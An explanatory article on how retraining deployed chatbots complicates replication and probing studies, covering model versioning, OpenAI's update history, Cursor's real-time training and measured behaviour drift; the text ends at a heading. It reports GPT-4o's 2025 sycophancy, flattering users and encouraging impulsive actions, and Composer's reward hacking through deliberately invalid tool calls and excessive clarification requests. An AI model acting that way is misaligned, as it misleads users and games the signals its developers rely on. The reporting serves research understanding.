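# How retraining deployed chatbots affects the replication of studies and the probing of internal representations

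## What is a hosted chatbot, and what does it take to replicate a study of one?

A hosted chatbot is a program, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that runs on a company's own servers. People use it through a chat page or through a programming interface (API) that lets their own software send and receive text. The chatbot is built on a language model, a very large mathematical function that takes a text and computes how likely each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary is to come next. Companies replace the model from time to time, often without changing the product's name. This is a problem for the psychologists, linguists and computer scientists who now publish experiments on these products, because the usual check on an experiment is replication, which means repeating the study to see whether the finding holds. If the model has changed in the meantime, it is unclear what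 the second experiment tests.

Cassandra Jacobs, an assistant professor of linguistics at the University at Buffalo, raised this problem early, in a blog post titled "Why ChatGPT is bad for open psycholinguistics". Psycholinguistics is the experimental study of how people produce and understand language, and Jacobs worried that colleagues would use ChatGPT to write the example sentences for their experiments. The post is undated, but Jacobs's follow-up, *Revisiting generative AI in psycholinguistics* (2026), places it in late April 2023.

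The argument is that OpenAI updates ChatGPT's parameters "approximately weekly", so the model's internal representations of the same sentence may change from one version to the next. The versions are also too large for outsiders to store, so nobody outside the company can compare two of them to measure the change, and nobody can later check a result from one week's ChatGPT.

Jacobs's second complaint about replicability was that the service picks its words partly at random, so the same question can get a different answer a minute later. This would happen even if the model's parameters never changed. A researcher can deal with it by asking many times and reporting how often each answer comes up, but repetition can't recover an old set of parameters. In *Revisiting generative AI in psycholinguistics*, Jacobs leaves out the weekly figure (how often updates happen is an empirical matter) but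 still objects that results differ substantially between versions from one provider, and between providers that host the same model. Others have since made similar complaints in journals. McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues (2026), in *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility*, urge psychologists to prefer open models and to standardise how they report their use of language models.

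### Weights and activations

To see what an update changes, it helps to look at one layer of a neural network, in miniature:

h = f(Wx)

Here x is the list of numbers that comes into the layer, W is a grid of numbers called weights or parameters, f is a simple function that the layer applies to each result, and h is the list of numbers that comes out, called activations. A layer is many units side by side. *Simple Neural Networks and Neural Language Models*, a set of Stanford teaching slides, describes a single unit as a weighted sum of inputs plus a constant called the bias, followed by f. The formula above leaves out the bias.

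Suppose f turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone, and W has the rows (1, −1) and (0.5, 2). One user's input, x = (2, 1), gives Wx = (1, 3), so h = (1, 3). Another user's input, x = (1, 2), gives Wx = (−1, 4.5), so h = (0, 4.5). The layer uses the same W for both users but computes new activations for each input. Those activations exist only during the calculation.

Now the company trains the model further, and the rows of W become (0.8, −1) and (0.5, 2.1). The first user sends (2, 1) again, and h is now (0.6, 3.1). Representation drift is this change in the activations for the same input when the weights change. A real chatbot has many layers, each more complicated than this one, and up to hundreds of billions of weights, but its activations still depend on both the weights and the input.

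The distinction clarifies the claim in Jacobs's follow-up that each model "is updated in response to the inputs that we give it", both during a conversation and over the long term. During a conversation, W does not change. The earlier turns become part of x, which changes h and therefore the answer. A researcher can undo this by opening a new conversation, but cannot undo a change to W.

### The parts of a hosted chatbot

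The language model is only one component of the product. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, define a closed model as the whole hidden procedure between the text a user sends and the text that comes back. A company can change any of the following parts without touching the others:

- The weights, through further training or by swapping in a different model.
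- The system prompt, a set of instructions that the company places ahead of the user's text. Most companies keep it secret; Michaelov and colleagues mention Claude as one of the few products for which any of it is public. Small differences in wording can shift a model's output a good deal.
- Stored memory of the user, meaning material from past chats that the product adds to new ones. Two researchers who type the same question may in effect submit different inputs.
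- Filters, which check text on the way in or out and can block or alter an answer.
- Routing, the software that decides which of several models handles a request.
- Sampling settings, which govern how the product picks a token from the probabilities. A common method divides the model's raw score z for each token by a "temperature" T, so that token i has probability exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T). With T near zero the likeliest token nearly always wins; a higher T lets unlikely ones through more often.
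- The serving software and hardware, including quantization, which stores the weights with fewer digits to save memory.

Only the first of these changes what the model has learned. Routing is a borderline case, because a request sent to a different model is processed with different weights even though nobody has retrained anything.

The companies' documentation shows that these parts can change independently. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic commits to keeping the weights fixed for each model name, but warns that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around them can change, occasionally causing minor differences in behaviour. OpenAI rebuilt its serving software on February 3, 2026, making GPT-5.2 about 40% faster without changing its weights, according to its *Changelog* (2026).

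OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22. According to a later entry in its *Changelog*, it fixed a bug on September 25 that had degraded both models' understanding of images. It advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations, but did not say whether the fix changed any weights. Either way, anyone who tested the models on images in the first three days also measured the effects of the bug, and the models kept the same names after the fix.

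When a closed product's behaviour changes, or differs from a rival's, an outsider cannot tell which component is responsible. Michaelov and colleagues call this the credit assignment problem. For example, a product with a calculator attached will do better at arithmetic than its language model would alone. So "ChatGPT got worse at this task" is a claim about the product, and attributing the decline to the model's weights requires further evidence.

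### Aliases, snapshots and checkpoints

Researchers who use an API choose a model by name, which may be an alias or a snapshot. An alias is a name that the provider may point at new weights. For example, OpenAI's *Chat Latest* explains that the alias `chat-latest` points to the latest model in ChatGPT and that the company will regularly update the underlying model. A snapshot is a version that the provider promises not to change. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-5.5* lists the short name `gpt-5.5` beside the dated snapshot `gpt-5.5-2026-04-23`, and a careful study would use and report the dated one.

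The presence or absence of a date in a model's name does not reliably show whether the name refers to a snapshot or an alias. Anthropic's `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the most recent dated version, but the later `claude-sonnet-4-6` is itself a snapshot. Anthropic says it is a common misconception that names like `claude-sonnet-4-6` move to newer versions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists only `gpt-6-astra`, with no dated version. OpenAI also uses the word "snapshot" loosely, and its changelog mentions an update to "the chat-latest snapshot", which contradicts the definition above. Readers may therefore be unable to tell which weights produced the data if a methods section reports only "we used ChatGPT" or a bare model name.

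A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved at one moment of training, and anyone who has it can run the model. A snapshot only lets the customer send text to a version that the provider holds, for as long as the provider keeps it running.

### What counts as repeating a study

Suppose a psycholinguist gives a chatbot 100 ambiguous sentences, 20 times each, and reports that 80% of the answers match the reading most people prefer. A second researcher might do several different things that people call replication.

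She could rerun the analysis, applying the original code to the 2,000 saved answers to see whether it gives 80% again. She wouldn't need the chatbot for this, as long as the first researcher kept the answers.

She could do an exact replication by sending the same sentences to the same weights and collecting new answers. Since the product samples at random, she should expect a rate close to 80%, not the same 2,000 answers. Strictly, she also needs the same system prompt, filters and settings, which she usually cannot check for a closed product.

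Or she could run the study on another model, to find out how far the result generalises.

A change of weights rules out an exact replication, permanently if the provider has withdrawn the old version. Research on retired models "expires along with these models", as Michaelov and colleagues put it. Researchers can still reanalyse the saved answers or test other models. But a researcher who repeats the experiment on "the same" chatbot after an update is testing a different model, without being told. If the rate is still about 80%, the finding looks more robust than before. The main problem arises if the rate has dropped to 55%, because she cannot tell whether the original result was a fluke or the new weights behave differently.

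How much a replication needs the original model depends on what the first study claimed. Ong (2024) distinguishes several ways cognitive scientists use language models. In "GPT-ology", the model itself is the subject of the experiment. Other researchers treat models as computational theories of human thought, and in "silicon sampling" the model's answers stand in for those of human participants. Replicating a claim about one particular model requires that model, but a claim about language models in general, or about people, should hold when tested with other models too. If it held only for one week's version of ChatGPT, that failure would be worth knowing about.

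Some results hardly depend on replication. Michaelov and colleagues accept the use of closed models for existence proofs and for solutions that a person can verify independently. A mathematical proof, for example, stays correct after a company retires the model that produced it.

### Probes

So far the experiments have used only inputs and outputs. Jacobs's worry about drift concerns what happens in between, and the standard instrument there is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from a model's activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, is

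p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here h is the vector of activations at a chosen layer, w is a list of numbers of the same length, and w·h is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. The constant b shifts that sum, and the sigmoid converts the result to p, a number between 0 and 1. To build a probe for truth, a researcher runs many statements labeled true or false through the model, records h for each, and adjusts w and b until p is near 1 for the true statements and near 0 for the false ones. The model's own weights don't change. The researcher then tests whether the probe also separates true from false statements that weren't used to fit it.

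The toy layer from earlier shows why drift might be a problem. A probe with w = (2, −1) and b = 1.5 maps the old activations (1, 3) to sigmoid(0.5), about 0.62, which counts as "true". After retraining, the same sentence produces the activations (0.6, 3.1), and the same probe gives sigmoid(−0.4), about 0.40, which counts as "false". These numbers are invented and don't show how far activations move in practice.

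Researchers have used such instruments with some success. Scientific American's *How Does ChatGPT Think?* describes a model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained from scratch on written sequences of moves in the board game Othello. A second, smaller model could recover the positions of the disks from the first model's activations, even though that model had received only lists of moves. Andy Zou and colleagues told a language model several times to lie or to tell the truth and measured how its activations differed. They then used the difference to judge whether new answers were truthful, with more than 90% accuracy on a simple lie-detection task.

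A successful probe shows that the activations carry the information, but not that the model uses it. If the probe reads its property entirely from the second number in h, and the next layer multiplies that number by zero, the probe works perfectly even though the property has no effect on the output. To show that the model uses the information, researchers have to intervene. Zou's group did so by adding the truthfulness pattern to the activations, and the model's answers became more honest. Interventions have limits too. Peter Hase, a researcher at Anthropic, found that editing layers could also change a model's answer when a popular tracing method had not identified those layers as crucial.

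### Levels of access

Whether anyone can run such a study on a given chatbot depends on what the provider lets out.

A chat page gives researchers only text, the minimum level of access. Text is enough for behavioural tests, which use only inputs and outputs, but output probabilities allow finer ones. For example, a researcher can test a model's grammar by comparing the probabilities of "are" and "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", even if the model would most likely have continued with some other word. Asking the chatbot which sentence is correct is a poor substitute because it tests the ability to answer questions about grammar, which favours larger and more heavily trained models. Asking it for the probabilities is also unreliable, since the figures it writes may not match the ones it computed.

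Some APIs return probabilities for the most likely tokens, but Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, both now withdrawn, that returns them for tokens the researcher chooses. Researchers may be getting less access over time. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026 as its most capable model, returns no probabilities and accepts no custom temperature.

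Probing requires activations, and Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model that provides them. A researcher who has a model's weights can compute activations and probabilities for any input, intervene on them, train the model further, and keep a copy. Researchers without the hardware to run a large model can still get activations through the National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States, which lets them read the internal states of widely used open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) on remote machines.

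The part of Jacobs's argument about replication applies directly to ChatGPT, since outsiders run behavioural studies on it and an update can make the original model unavailable. The part about drifting representations concerns activations, which the public service has never released. An outside laboratory could not have probed ChatGPT in April 2023 even if OpenAI had frozen the weights, so an update could not have disrupted such a study. The concern is practical for company staff, who can read the activations. Outsiders who want to know how serious it is have to study open-weight models, because they can download successive versions and compare them directly.

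## How often are the weights replaced, and do users' conversations shape them?

OpenAI announced changes to ChatGPT's model less often than Jacobs's figure of "approximately weekly." Its *ChatGPT release notes* go back to December 15, 2022, about two weeks after the chatbot's launch, when the company reported that ChatGPT had become less likely to refuse questions. It announced more improvements to the model on January 9, January 30 and February 13, 2023, after gaps of 25, 21 and 14 days. It also gave paying subscribers other models to choose from, adding a faster version called Turbo on February 9 and GPT-4 on March 14. The notes record no other model change before Jacobs's post in late April. Counting every entry, including the ones about subscriptions and plugins, gives only seven in about nineteen weeks.

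The public record from those months doesn't support the weekly figure, but OpenAI could have changed the weights more often than it said.

Announced updates were further apart for GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. A separate log, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, lists six updates to the model, which kept the same name throughout: August 12, September 3 and November 20, 2024, then January 29, March 27 and April 25, 2025. They were 51 days apart on average. (In May 2025 OpenAI counted five "major" updates but didn't list them, so it is unclear which one it left out.) The January update moved the end of the model's training data from November 2023 to June 2024, so the model's knowledge changed as well as its manner.

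### Ten changes in twelve months

The table below covers the twelve months to October 30, 2026, and includes only changes to the model that answers by default in an ordinary ChatGPT conversation. It leaves out voice, image and coding models, reasoning models that the user has to select, and product features, which make up most of the log. For instance, only one of the sixteen items OpenAI dated September 29, 2026 introduced a new text model, and ordinary chat did not use it.

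| Date | What OpenAI announced | Days since the previous change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 12, 2025 | GPT-5.1, replacing GPT-5 | |
| December 11, 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 29 |
| February 10, 2026 | Update to GPT-5.2 Instant | 61 |
| March 3, 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | 21 |
| March 16, 2026 | Update to GPT-5.3 Instant | 13 |
| May 5, 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | 50 |
| May 28, 2026 | Update to GPT-5.5 Instant | 23 |
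| June 24, 2026 | Second update to GPT-5.5 Instant | 27 |
| August 6, 2026 | Updated GPT-5.6 Sol (Plus and Pro plans), GPT-5.6 Luna (Free and Go) | 43 |
| October 7, 2026 | GPT-6 Sol (most paid plans), GPT-6 Luna (Free and Go) | 62 |

The average gap is about 37 days, and the shortest is 13.

OpenAI rarely says outright that an update changed the weights, but its API log can help identify such updates. OpenAI created or moved an alias for ChatGPT's current model within a day of each of the ten changes. The log has no entry for January 22, 2026, when OpenAI altered the personality of GPT-5.2 Instant by rewriting the system prompt. So OpenAI seems to update the alias when the model changes, but not when only the system prompt does. This is decent evidence, though not proof, that the ten changes involved new weights.

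These gaps are much longer than a week but much shorter than a research project. If a researcher had started collecting data from ChatGPT on a random day between the first and last dates in the table, the chance of an announced change during collection would have been about 19% for a one-week study and about 68% for a four-week study. Because no gap exceeded 62 days, anyone who repeated the study ten weeks later would have been testing a different default model. Jacobs's argument about replication therefore still holds after the weekly figure is corrected.

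A model's name does not always identify its version. Four of the ten changes left the name unchanged, so a paper that reports using "GPT-5.5 Instant" in the summer of 2026 could refer to any of three versions.

New model names sometimes appear faster than that. In the API, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol on September 22 and GPT-6.1 Sol on September 29. GPT-6.2 Sol followed on November 18, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, a page that collects companies' announcements. New names are less of a problem for replication, since a researcher who writes down the full name at least records which release she used.

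### How OpenAI makes an update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after the company had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, gives the fullest description of what happens between two versions. It says that each of the model's main updates involved new post-training, which is training done after the initial training on large text collections. This is as close as OpenAI comes to confirming that the weights changed each time.

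OpenAI starts with a base model, which has learned to predict text but not yet to behave like an assistant. It first uses supervised fine-tuning to train the model to imitate a broad set of good answers, some written by people and some by existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to a prompt and the training system scores them, then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

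The score combines several reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it. In its simplest form the combination would be

R = a₁r₁ + a₂r₂ + … + aₙrₙ

where each r is the score on one signal and each a sets how much that signal counts. (The a's are settings that people at OpenAI choose. They are not the weights of the model.) OpenAI hasn't published its signals or their relative importance, and the real formula may well be more complicated. But it does say that the choice of signals and their balance shape how the model ends up behaving.

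OpenAI's staff usually develop many small adjustments to this process separately, test each one, and then combine them into a single candidate. The candidate then goes through several checks:

- Offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions on mathematics, coding, chat quality, personality and so on.
- Hands-on sessions in which experienced staff talk to the model. OpenAI calls these "vibe checks".
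- Safety evaluations, which can block a launch. In 2025 they dealt mostly with harm that a malicious user might cause.
- An A/B test, in which a small number of real users get the new model and the company compares their votes, preferences and usage with everyone else's.

If the results look good, OpenAI rolls the model out to everyone.

OpenAI describes post-training as starting from a base model, but doesn't say whether an update continues from the weights already in use. If each version is trained from a base model rather than from the previous version, there is less reason to expect the internal representations of successive GPT-4o versions to correspond. During an A/B test, some users are also talking to a version that OpenAI hasn't released and may never release.

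### The sycophancy update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o on April 24 and 25, 2025. Users soon found that it flattered them. By the company's account, it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. This behaviour, which OpenAI calls sycophancy, arose partly because the company had trained the model on users' reactions.

For this update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes on ChatGPT's answers. This was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to like answers that agree with them.

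Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main reward signal and 0.4 on the votes signal, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 90% of the total, the frank answer scores higher, 0.76 to 0.54. If the two signals count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.60. Once the votes count for more than 37.5%, every round of training makes flattery a little more likely, although nobody set out to reward it.

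The users' votes were probably not the only cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A few days earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had given a simpler but compatible explanation, that it had relied too heavily on short-term feedback and hadn't considered how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. OpenAI published no experiment that removes one change at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much the votes contributed.

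OpenAI's checks missed the sycophancy. The offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of the ones used for launch decisions measured it. Researchers at the company were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but that work was not yet part of the launch process. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they were mostly concerned about its tone and style. In the A/B test, the people who tried the new model seemed to like it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

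The A/B test was a particularly weak safeguard because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, the same kind of data used in the new reward signal. If a model has learned to win approval by flattering people, a test that counts approval will tend to show an improvement.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which was the quickest way to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

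"GPT-4o in ChatGPT" therefore meant several different things within one week. It used the old weights until April 24, the new weights from April 25, the new weights with different instructions from late on April 27, and the old weights again after the rollback finished. On April 24 and during the rollback, which version answered depended on how far the changeover had progressed. A study that ran from Wednesday to Wednesday and pooled its answers would have mixed all of these versions. One that compared the first day with the last might have found no difference and concluded that the model had been stable.

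### Changes that OpenAI did not announce

OpenAI didn't announce the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. In a release-notes entry dated April 25, it described better timing in saving memories, better problem-solving in science and mathematics, and a more "proactive" manner, but didn't mention the new reward signal. In its May 2 account, the company admitted that it had included too little in its notes and promised to tell users about model updates, subtle or not.

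OpenAI hasn't fully kept that promise. On June 6, 2025, it wrote in its log that it was withdrawing a version of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, that it had deployed less than a week earlier. The new version was supposed to improve the length of answers, but automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flagged as problematic. The log has no entry for the deployment itself, so someone who relied on it would have learned of the change only because OpenAI withdrew it.

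In another case, OpenAI changed the settings that let users choose how long GPT-5.2 Thinking reasons before it answers. On February 4, 2026, the company disclosed that it had shortened the Standard and Light settings on January 10 and had mistakenly shortened Extended too. It then restored Extended. People who chose that setting had been getting less reasoning for 25 days, with no notice in the log. OpenAI also said that it periodically adjusts these defaults as a result of experiments.

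OpenAI's logs also differ from each other. On August 22, 2026, the *Model Release Notes* listed only four of the nine changes in the table above that had happened by then, omitting the launches of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 Instant, among others. Neither that log nor the ChatGPT release notes record when GPT-5.5 Thinking arrived in ChatGPT, although the entries for May 28 imply it was already there. When OpenAI updated the alias `chatgpt-4o-latest` in March 2025, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted that the API changelog did not mention the update. The changelog still had no entry for it in November 2026. Willison called the alias risky to build software on because it tended to change without warning.

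So ten a year is a minimum. Nobody outside the company can count its unannounced changes or reliably estimate their number from the few that became known, because those are mostly the ones that caused trouble.

The weights may also differ between users on the same day. Since October 2026, most paying users have had GPT-6 Sol by default, and free users have had GPT-6 Luna. Rollouts take a day or more, and A/B tests give some accounts a candidate model. In July 2026, users who had used up their allowance for GPT-5.5 Instant were switched to a smaller model, GPT-5.5 Instant Mini, which did not appear in the model menu. A research assistant who pasted several hundred test sentences into the chat page could therefore have switched models partway through collecting her data.

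OpenAI sometimes announces a change but cannot describe it. In August 2024 it wrote that ChatGPT users tended to prefer its latest version of GPT-4o. It said it would like to explain exactly how the answers differed, but that how to measure and communicate such differences was still a research problem.

### Training on users' reactions every few hours

Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, updates its own coding model, Composer, much more often than this. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (reinforcement learning), Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a system that can deploy a new checkpoint as often as every five hours.

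In each cycle, the current checkpoint answers programmers' requests, and Cursor's software records what people do next, such as whether they keep Composer's code or send an annoyed reply. The company converts billions of tokens of these interactions into reward signals, which it uses to calculate an adjustment to all of the model's weights. It then tests the adjusted model, partly on its own benchmark, CursorBench, to check that nothing has got significantly worse. If the model passes, it replaces the old checkpoint.

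One technical reason for the hurry is that reinforcement learning works best on data produced by the model being trained, called on-policy data. If the company trained today's model on reactions to last month's, it would be correcting habits that the model might no longer have. Jackson and colleagues say that even with on-policy data the signal is noisy and they need very large batches to make progress.

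Cursor reports an A/B test of the method on Composer 1.5. The model's code edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's project, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. Cursor doesn't give the number of users, the length of the test or any margin of error, or say whether the first two figures are relative changes or percentage points. Users reached Composer through Auto, the setting in which Cursor picks the model for them. I take these figures as the company's claim that the method helps somewhat. They are weak evidence of how much one checkpoint differs from the next.

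Reinforcement learning on live users can also fail in ways that look strange from outside. Jackson and colleagues give two examples of reward hacking, in which a model learns to raise its score without doing what the designers wanted.

The first involved tool calls, the commands with which Composer reads files or runs programs. Cursor originally discarded any training example in which the command was invalid. To illustrate the effect with my own numbers, suppose success scores +1, failure scores −1, and a discarded example counts as 0. If the model completes a task with probability p, a real attempt scores 2p − 1 on average. This is negative when p is below one half, so on those tasks an invalid command scores better than a real attempt. Composer started producing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, and Cursor fixed this by counting them as failures.

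The second was subtler. Part of the reward depended on the quality of Composer's edits, and a reply that only asked a question contained no edits to penalise. Training therefore pushed Composer towards asking for clarification whenever an edit was risky. Cursor wants Composer to do this sometimes, since requests are often ambiguous, but nothing in the reward function discouraged it from asking too often, and the rate of editing began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed the drop in its monitoring and changed the reward.

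If a psychologist studying how often AI assistants ask for clarification had tested Composer during that period, she might have reported a sensible tendency to ask before acting, when she had really measured a quirk of the reward function that Cursor was about to remove. If every candidate passed its tests, a week of data collection could span more than thirty sets of weights, and Jacobs's weekly figure would be far too low for this product.

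Composer is a coding model, and general chatbots may not work the same way. OpenAI's account of GPT-4o describes separate updates, each combining many adjustments and tested before launch, and its release notes don't describe anything like Cursor's loop for ChatGPT. Users' reactions have influenced both products, but the two differ in how directly and quickly this happens.

### What happens to a conversation

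The weights don't change while a user is typing in either of these systems, and they didn't in an earlier public experiment. In *BlenderBot 3*, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) describe a chatbot that Meta put on a public website for adults in the United States, aiming to improve it using its conversations. They call this continual learning, but add in a footnote that training would happen in successive large batches and that the model "is not updated online".

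BlenderBot 3 also shows how a chatbot can remember something without any training. After each message, the system may write a short summary and store it as text. If a user writes "Yes, it's all true, my cat is black!", the stored summary might be "I have a black cat." When the subject comes up again, the system retrieves that sentence and adds it to the model's input. The chatbot then appears to have learned about the cat, but its weights have not changed, and the next user's conversation is unaffected.

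Since June 2026 OpenAI has been introducing a version of ChatGPT's memory that updates automatically. By default, a temporary chat ignores both memory and the user's custom instructions, so it is a better place to run an experiment than an ordinary conversation. (Since August 2026 users have been able to switch personalisation on when they start one, so it's worth checking.)

Memory and retraining can still interact. In April 2025, OpenAI saw cases where stored memory made the sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence that it generally did so.

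When a company does train on conversations, the simplest method is to have the model imitate what users say. Shuster and colleagues point out that this works when both parties play similar roles, as in LIGHT, an earlier system which it improved greatly. It makes little sense for an assistant, because people don't want it to talk like someone asking for help. The alternatives are to learn from users' written comments, to infer a reward from whether their replies sound pleased or annoyed, or to add buttons and rankings to the page. OpenAI's votes are an example of the last method, and Cursor's system uses reactions that people give without being asked to rate anything.

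Shuster and colleagues also expected that ordinary users might not care enough to give useful feedback, and that some would try to corrupt the model, as users did to Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016. So part of their project was to develop training methods that could withstand hostile users.

BlenderBot 3 may be most useful here for its openness. Meta released the weights for versions with 3, 30 and 175 billion parameters, along with the code and the conversational training datasets. It also said it would publish conversations from the live site and updated versions of the model trained on them. With both, an outsider could compare the model before and after it was trained on users' conversations, and could read those conversations. OpenAI's account of GPT-4o and Cursor's account of Composer include neither the old weights nor the data.

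Whether a conversation can be used for training depends on the type of account. In May 2023 OpenAI let users switch off their chat history and said it would not train on conversations they had while it was off. Later entries mention a separate setting for "model improvement", and since September 2025 parents have been able to opt their teenage children out of training. An opt-out implies that OpenAI may otherwise use consumer conversations, but the company says it doesn't train its foundation models on connected medical records or on conversations that use them. Hiding a conversation or locking it with a PIN doesn't change whether it can be used for training.

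Business accounts have had stricter limits on training. When OpenAI introduced its Team plan in January 2024, it said it did not train on customers' business data or conversations, as was already true for Enterprise customers.

A psycholinguist who types unpublished test sentences into a personal account without opting out gives OpenAI permission to train on them, and that training could distort a later version's results on the same test. In July 2026 the company began offering academics a free year in a separate workspace with what it calls business data protections. Up to five people can share a workspace if a faculty member or postdoctoral researcher applies.

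## How much do answers change from one version to the next?

New weights matter to a study only if they change the model's answers. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) was the first well-known attempt to measure such changes. OpenAI was then offering two snapshots of each of its main models, GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5, one from March 2023 and one from June. The researchers sent the same questions to both snapshots of each model through the API, with the default system prompt and a temperature of 0.1, which removes most of the randomness.

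The revised paper covers eight tasks:

| Task | What the score counts | GPT-4, March to June | GPT-3.5, March to June |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Saying whether a number is prime (1,000 numbers) | Correct answers | 84.0% to 51.1% | 49.6% to 76.2% |
| Counting the "happy" numbers in a range (500 ranges) | Exactly correct counts | 83.6% to 35.2% | 30.6% to 48.2% |
| Sensitive questions (100) | Direct answers | 21.0% to 5.0% | 2.0% to 8.0% |
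| Questions from opinion polls (1,506) | Any opinion given | 97.6% to 22.1% | Nearly all, up 2 points |
| Easy programming problems (50) | Code that passes its tests exactly as the model wrote it | 52.0% to 10.0% | 22.0% to 2.0% |
| Questions that need several Wikipedia searches | Exact matches | 1.2% to 37.8% | Down almost 9 points |
| US medical licensing exam | Correct answers | 86.6% to 82.4% | Down 0.8 points |
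| Visual puzzles (467) | Exact matches | About 27%, up 2 points | About 12%, up 2 points |

(A happy number is one that eventually reaches 1 if you keep replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits. For example, 13 gives 1 + 9 = 10, and 10 gives 1.)

The two models often moved in opposite directions. Zou said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say in general whether either was getting better or worse. Readers also can't use the table to estimate the size of a typical change, because Chen and colleagues wanted to show that large changes happen on simple tasks and did not claim that their tasks represented everything people do with ChatGPT.

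### The test with only prime numbers

The first version of the paper, released in July 2023, had a more dramatic result. GPT-4 correctly labeled 97.6% of 500 numbers in March and 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American, and some headlines said ChatGPT was getting stupider.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that all 500 numbers were prime. They argued that GPT-4 had mostly been guessing in both months, and that its usual guess had changed from "prime" in March to "composite" (not prime) in June.

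To see why this matters, suppose that a share q of the numbers in a test are prime. If a model labels a share a of the primes correctly and a share b of the composites, its accuracy is

A = q·a + (1 − q)·b

A model that always answers "prime" has a = 1 and b = 0. It scores 100% on a test made only of primes and 50% on a test that is half composites. A model that always answers "composite" scores 0% and 50% on the same tests. Neither model distinguishes primes from composites, but replacing the first model with the second would lower the score on the primes-only test from 100% to 0% and leave the score on the mixed test unchanged.

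Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers to the test, which is why GPT-4's accuracy in the revised paper falls from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. The old and new June figures are consistent, since GPT-4 got 12 of the 500 primes (2.4%) and 499 of the 500 composites right, a total of 511 out of 1,000. If the March answers on the primes were also kept from the original paper, GPT-4 got 488 of those right and must have got 352 of the composites right, or about 70%, to reach 84.0%.

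We can also use these rates to estimate how each version would do on random whole numbers from 1,000 to 20,000, the range the researchers used. Only about 11% of these numbers are prime.

| Numbers in the test | Always "prime" | Always "composite" | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 primes | 100% | 0% | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| 500 primes and 500 composites | 50% | 50% | 84.0% | 51.1% |
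| Random numbers (calculated) | 11% | 89% | about 73% | about 89% |

On random numbers, the June version would have scored higher, even though it did little more than answer "composite" every time. So the same change in behaviour can look like a collapse, a large decline or an improvement, depending on the mix of questions.

Narayanan and Kapoor went further and called all four models "equally awful" at the task. They tested the models on 500 composites of their own, and the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime". Their composites were harder than those used for the 70% figure above, because they left out every number with a factor below 30 so that a model couldn't take shortcuts such as looking at the last digit. Chen and colleagues sampled from all composites in the range, about two thirds of which are divisible by 2 or 5. In the examples they print, the March version rejected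 16450 because it is even and 9175 because it is divisible by 5, but got the division wrong when it checked whether 4323 is divisible by 3. It may have recognised the easy composites and called most of the hard ones prime, which would explain why the two results differ.

GPT-4's responses to the prompt, which asked it to think step by step, also changed. The March version wrote out its steps and averaged 638 characters per answer, while the June version averaged about 4, enough for little more than a "yes" or "no". When Chen and colleagues removed the request for steps, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%. Most of the gap between the versions therefore appeared only when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning.

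Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced the short answers but doubted that the March version's reasoning was real. In one response, it listed every prime it needed to try as a divisor of 19997, then simply asserted that none of them worked. Chen and colleagues read eight of the March responses, judged the logic mostly sound, and counted seven correct conclusions. The two groups were looking at slightly different things, and nobody has a clear rule for when listing possible divisors counts as testing them.

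The happy-number task, which Chen and colleagues added after the reply, is harder to explain by a switch between "yes" and "no", since the model has to give a count. The March version scored 83.6% when asked for steps and 27.0% when not. The June version scored 35.2% and 32.0%, and nearly always answered that a range contained either no happy numbers or one. It clearly helped to write out the steps. The June version might still have been able to do the arithmetic if a different prompt had got it to write them, but these results don't show whether it could.

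### Ability and behaviour

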